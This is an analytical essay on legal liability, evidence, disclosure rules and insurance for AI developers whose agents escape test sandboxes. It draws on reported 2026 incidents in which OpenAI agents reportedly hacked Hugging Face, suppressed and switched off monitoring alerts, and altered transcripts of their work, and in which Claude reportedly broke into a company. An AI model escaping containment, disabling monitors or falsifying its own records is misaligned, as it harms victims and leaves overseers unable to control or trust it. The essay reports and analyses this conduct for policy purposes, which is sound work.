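A liability rule gives a developer little reason for caution if victims can't prove their cases or if the developer couldn't pay for the harm. Both problems are serious with AI agents, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence and the worst losses could exceed its assets.

### Who holds the evidence

Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the July break-in but couldn't tell whose AI was responsible. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that the company had to make decisions about notifying insurers, clients and the police without knowing whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

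A negligence claim depends on how the agent left the developer's sandbox and what the developer's staff knew. The victim can't establish either from its own logs, which record only what the agent did inside the victim's systems.

| What the claimant has to prove | Best evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's agent did it | The victim's server logs, matched with the developer's network records | Victim and developer |
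| The barriers were weak | Network settings, lists of services the sandbox could contact, results of earlier tests | Developer or outside evaluator |
| The developer had notice | Alerts, incident tickets, messages between staff | Developer |
| Better containment would have prevented the harm | Transcripts of what the agents tried, and where they failed | Developer |
| The victim suffered a loss | Invoices, staff time, lost sales | Victim |

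American claimants can demand a developer's records through *discovery*, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, but they generally have to file a lawsuit first, with enough facts to keep a judge from dismissing it. A state attorney general can subpoena records before suing. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued six weeks later.

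California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. The figures count losses of control, not successful attacks. A private victim relying on published reports would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

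Outside researchers can't compel a company to give them anything. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and June, which matter most for notice.

Evidence can also disappear by accident, as the agents' first message board did when OpenAI rebuilt its package server on July 6. In federal court, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to keep it from its opponent. The duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and on July 6 OpenAI knew of no attack through that server on anyone outside the company. Now that the attorneys general have asked for evidence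 to be preserved, OpenAI can no longer argue that a lawsuit is unforeseeable.

Agents had also altered some of the transcripts in the OpenAI case, so claimants too need a standard that requires records the model can't access. Those records should cover network traffic and staff decisions as well as the model's own account of its work.

The September 20 breach shows why the timing of staff decisions matters. By one account, an OpenAI employee began reviewing the alert within minutes. California alleges that the run continued for two hours after detection. Both could be true if someone opened the alert promptly but took two hours to stop the run. OpenAI's August rule allows at most an hour for the most serious alerts, so a record of who decided what, and when, could be the most important document in a case like this.

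### Inferring carelessness from the escape

A claimant can sometimes win without most of these records. Anat Lior told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that without studying the car's software.

Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He didn't know what had gone wrong, but the court allowed his claim because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. The claimant must also show that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. In California, the defendant then has to produce evidence that it took care.

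A plaintiff can easily establish control when a developer runs its own test, but this is harder when an outside evaluator built the environment. *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944) might help in the second case. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required all of them to explain their conduct. A company that Claude broke into could ask a court to treat Anthropic and Irregular the same way.

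The harder question is whether agents usually escape because of carelessness. Suppose one test in ten has careless containment, and agents escape from 5% of the careless tests but only 0.1% of the careful ones. In 10,000 tests, there would be 50 escapes from careless tests and nine from careful ones, so 85% of escapes would come from careless tests. If a more capable model escaped from 1% of the careful tests and still 5% of the careless ones, there would be 90 escapes from careful tests, and only 36% of all escapes would come from careless ones.

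Nobody knows how often containment failures result from negligence. The inference of negligence is strong for Anthropic's incidents, because a check would probably have revealed that a supposedly offline machine was still online. It is much weaker when an agent finds an unknown flaw in well-designed isolation, and it could weaken further as models improve. Europe's new product liability directive relies less on common experience, because it tells courts when to presume a defect.

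### Candour and its price

Developers decide how much evidence to create and how much to publish. Publishing helps other companies. For example, Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But publishing also helps people who want to sue.

In California's complaint against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the company's own disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Cameron notes that OpenAI's first statement in July said it expected such attacks to become more common. A later victim could quote that statement as evidence that the next attack was foreseeable.

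Suppose a company's lawyer reviews a containment plan that includes the sentence "Every sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic, and staff test this weekly." If staff miss a week and an agent gets out, the claimant will show the jury that sentence. If the plan is part of a framework published under California's SB 53, missing the test could also break the law. The lawyer may well prefer "We apply appropriate network controls", which is nearly impossible to breach but gives an engineer or inspector almost no information.

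Lawyers can also take charge of the investigation. *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a paper by the law firm Reed Smith and the safety-software company Haven Safety AI, advises separating routine safety reviews from investigations of severe incidents. Lawyers would direct the severe-incident investigations, and access would be restricted, to help keep them confidential. Attorney–client privilege protects what employees tell the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a claimant could still obtain the logs. Other developers probably couldn't learn much from an investigation run this way.

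Careful companies have some reason to keep good records anyway. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that thorough documentation can substantially reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is better evidence of what these professionals expect to reward than of how often well-documented companies win in court.

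### Protecting reports and rewarding compliance

Aviation offers a compromise between candour and accountability. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents, and federal law keeps its conclusions about their causes out of lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let a developer give a regulator a frank analysis of its mistakes, knowing that a victim couldn't use it as evidence in such a lawsuit. The victim could still demand the logs, alerts and staff messages.

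Such a rule would make it easier to carry out METR's proposal that developers track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few companies will offer that much access if everything the researchers conclude can become evidence against them.

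If the law protected everything in a report, a company could report a damaging fact in order to hide it. Legislators would therefore have to protect only the analysis and leave intact any duty to tell the victims. They could also make reporting compulsory, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam has urged (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). Combining a duty to report with protection for the analysis seems better than either alone, since voluntary reporting leaves out the companies with the most to hide. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a statute could also treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care.

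A *safe harbour* goes further by protecting a company from liability if it follows an approved standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A safe harbour would appeal to AI developers because they could find out before a test what the law expects.

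Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protection would remove the incentive to do more than the standard requires and could freeze safety practices while they are still immature. The objection is particularly strong for containment, because no agreed standard exists and developers would probably have a large say in writing the first one. A certificate also reflects only what an inspector saw at the time of the inspection. If an assessor had approved OpenAI's sandbox in April, the certificate would have been very weak evidence of containment after May, when staff saw agents reach the internet, which was forbidden.

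A more defensible rule would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed a demanding test. The victim could rebut that presumption by showing that the developer later received a warning or changed the sandbox, so the developer would still have to respond to its own alerts.

### What has reached the courts

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after the attack that the company would not sue "at this time". He instead asked OpenAI to commit $100 million and to release the agents' records for researchers to study, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

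On September 29, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission and to make the company change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

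LASST wasn't hacked, so it first has to show that it was harmed. It argues that it can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). This argument is plausible, since California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis in 2023, as long as the association hadn't spent the resources on the lawsuit itself. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law, but that law requires *knowing* access, so the difficulty over intent applies here too.

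On November 12, four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's AB 316, which bars a developer from pleading that its AI acted autonomously. In September, Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a case that began over ChatGPT's effects on users. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the judge had not ruled by mid-November.

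California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). On the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to the reasoning in the Hand formula.

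The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore owe far more for its assurances about safety than for the escapes. This gives its lawyers another reason to prefer vague assurances.

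No plaintiff in these suits seeks compensation for a company that an agent broke into. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants can get court orders and the return of money or property, but not damages. The cases may produce valuable evidence and settle whether a judge can order better containment, but they may not settle whether a developer owes a hacked company the cost of its investigation.

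### When the loss is bigger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $20 billion runs tests that carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $400 billion loss. The expected harm is 0.001 × $400 billion, or $400 million. But like the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example, the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million. If a better sandbox would remove the risk for $50 million, buying it would leave society $350 million better off and the firm $30 million worse off.

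Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the firm runs out of money under either rule. The leading developers are worth much more than $20 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expected to value Anthropic at over $1 trillion. But much of that value depends on future sales of AI, and a disaster caused by a developer's own model could destroy much of it before any victim got to court.

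Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most willing to press ahead may be the ones that most underestimate their own risks. Liability does little to restrain a company that believes it will never have to pay.

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages for smaller failures that came close to something much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In the example, the firm escapes liability for $380 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same weak containment also has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a minor break-in that costs $10 million. To make up for the $380 million, a court would have to add $380 million ÷ 0.05, or $7.6 billion, to the damages for the break-in. The firm would then have a strong financial reason to buy the $50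 million sandbox.

American law is an obstacle to an award that size. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million and would raise the firm's expected payment by only $4.5 million. Weil's side has a partial answer, because the Court has also considered potential harm, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual loss. But that case involved fraud, and California requires strong proof of malice, oppression or fraud before it allows punitive damages, so legislators would have to change the rule to allow them for ordinary carelessness.

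Juries also could not reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 chance, yet the right award would be $7.6 billion in the first case and $760 million in the second. A company that might owe billions for a minor break-in would have a powerful reason to keep it secret. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better alongside compulsory incident reporting.

### How insurers treat AI losses

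Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, can cover (The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The non-profits suing Anthropic quote this warning in their complaint.

Insurers can cope with one large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. They can't price a flaw in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will hardly ever see more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and a flaw in it would trigger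 all their claims together, the average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion at once.

Developers appear to have modest insurance cover. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. That would pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if the policy applied, but it is less than a thousandth of the $400 billion loss in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to settle claims.

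Insurers are limiting what ordinary business policies cover. Since January 2026, they have been able to attach standard clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its own exclusion.

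Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies, but these may cover containment failures poorly. Some cover only a model listed in the contract and used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. An unlisted research model that leaves its test environment might not be covered by either kind.

A victim may be better insured than the developer, since many companies insure themselves against cyberattacks. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue. An insurer could therefore bring the first negligence case over an escaped agent, even if the victim would rather stay on good terms with the developer.

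### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

Governments could require developers to carry more insurance than they would choose. Suppose the $20 billion firm must buy another $50 billion of cover. A fair premium for the catastrophe would be 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million. The firm already expected to pay $20 million, so the risk now costs it $70 million and the $50 million sandbox is worth buying. But the requirement works only if the insurer notices the better sandbox and stops charging for the risk. If the premium stays the same, the sandbox still saves the firm just $20 million, so the firm won't buy it.

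Van der Merwe and colleagues note doubts about whether insurers can and will supervise their customers this closely. Insurers also usually insist on a cap on what they owe. $50 billion is about a hundred times the single loss that Kalinich thought the industry could absorb, so nobody may be willing to sell the required policy. The requirement would then amount to a ban on the activity, which some people would welcome.

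Nuclear power companies deal with a similar shortage by pooling. Under the current terms of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large American reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute too, at more than $150 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the roughly $16 billion this arrangement can pay out, though Kierans and colleagues stress that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can cause.

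An AI pool would have far fewer members. Five developers that each pledged $10 billion could raise $50 billion, or an eighth of the loss in the example. A careful company would also pay for its rivals' mistakes, and a disaster at one developer could cut every member's value just when the pool needed their money. The main advantage is that competitors would have a financial reason to inspect each other's sandboxes. American nuclear operators grade one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

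### Evidence from other hazards

Compulsory cover has improved safety in some industries. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. These were mostly small firms and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply. Like the $20 billion developer, these firms could cause more damage than they could pay for.

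How insurers set prices also affects safety. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that when one state closed a public fund that paid for clean-ups and left owners of underground fuel tanks to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurers charged more for old or badly protected tanks, so owners had a reason to replace them.

Insurance can also make people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that compulsory car insurance in American states led to more traffic deaths, probably because insured drivers had less to lose. They also found more deaths where no-fault laws reduced drivers' liability, which suggests that the threat of being sued affects behaviour.

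Extra caution isn't always useful, though. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared patients in the US military's health system who could sue for malpractice with those who couldn't. Hospitals spent about 5% less on the patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Similarly, an AI developer worried about lawsuits might spend money on paperwork that would help its defense in court but wouldn't make the sandbox harder to escape.

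The fuel tanks are the most encouraging comparison but also the least like AI. Insurers had hundreds of thousands of similar tanks to learn from, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers, and their models get better at escaping every few months. An insurer would therefore have to rely on direct tests, for example by refusing cover until a sandbox had withstood a serious escape attempt by the strongest available model.

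Companies may also respond to liability by moving risky work to small firms, which can go bankrupt if somebody sues. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could do the same by giving its most dangerous tests to a small outside evaluator with few assets, unless the law kept the developer liable for the whole loss or required it to make sure the evaluator was insured.
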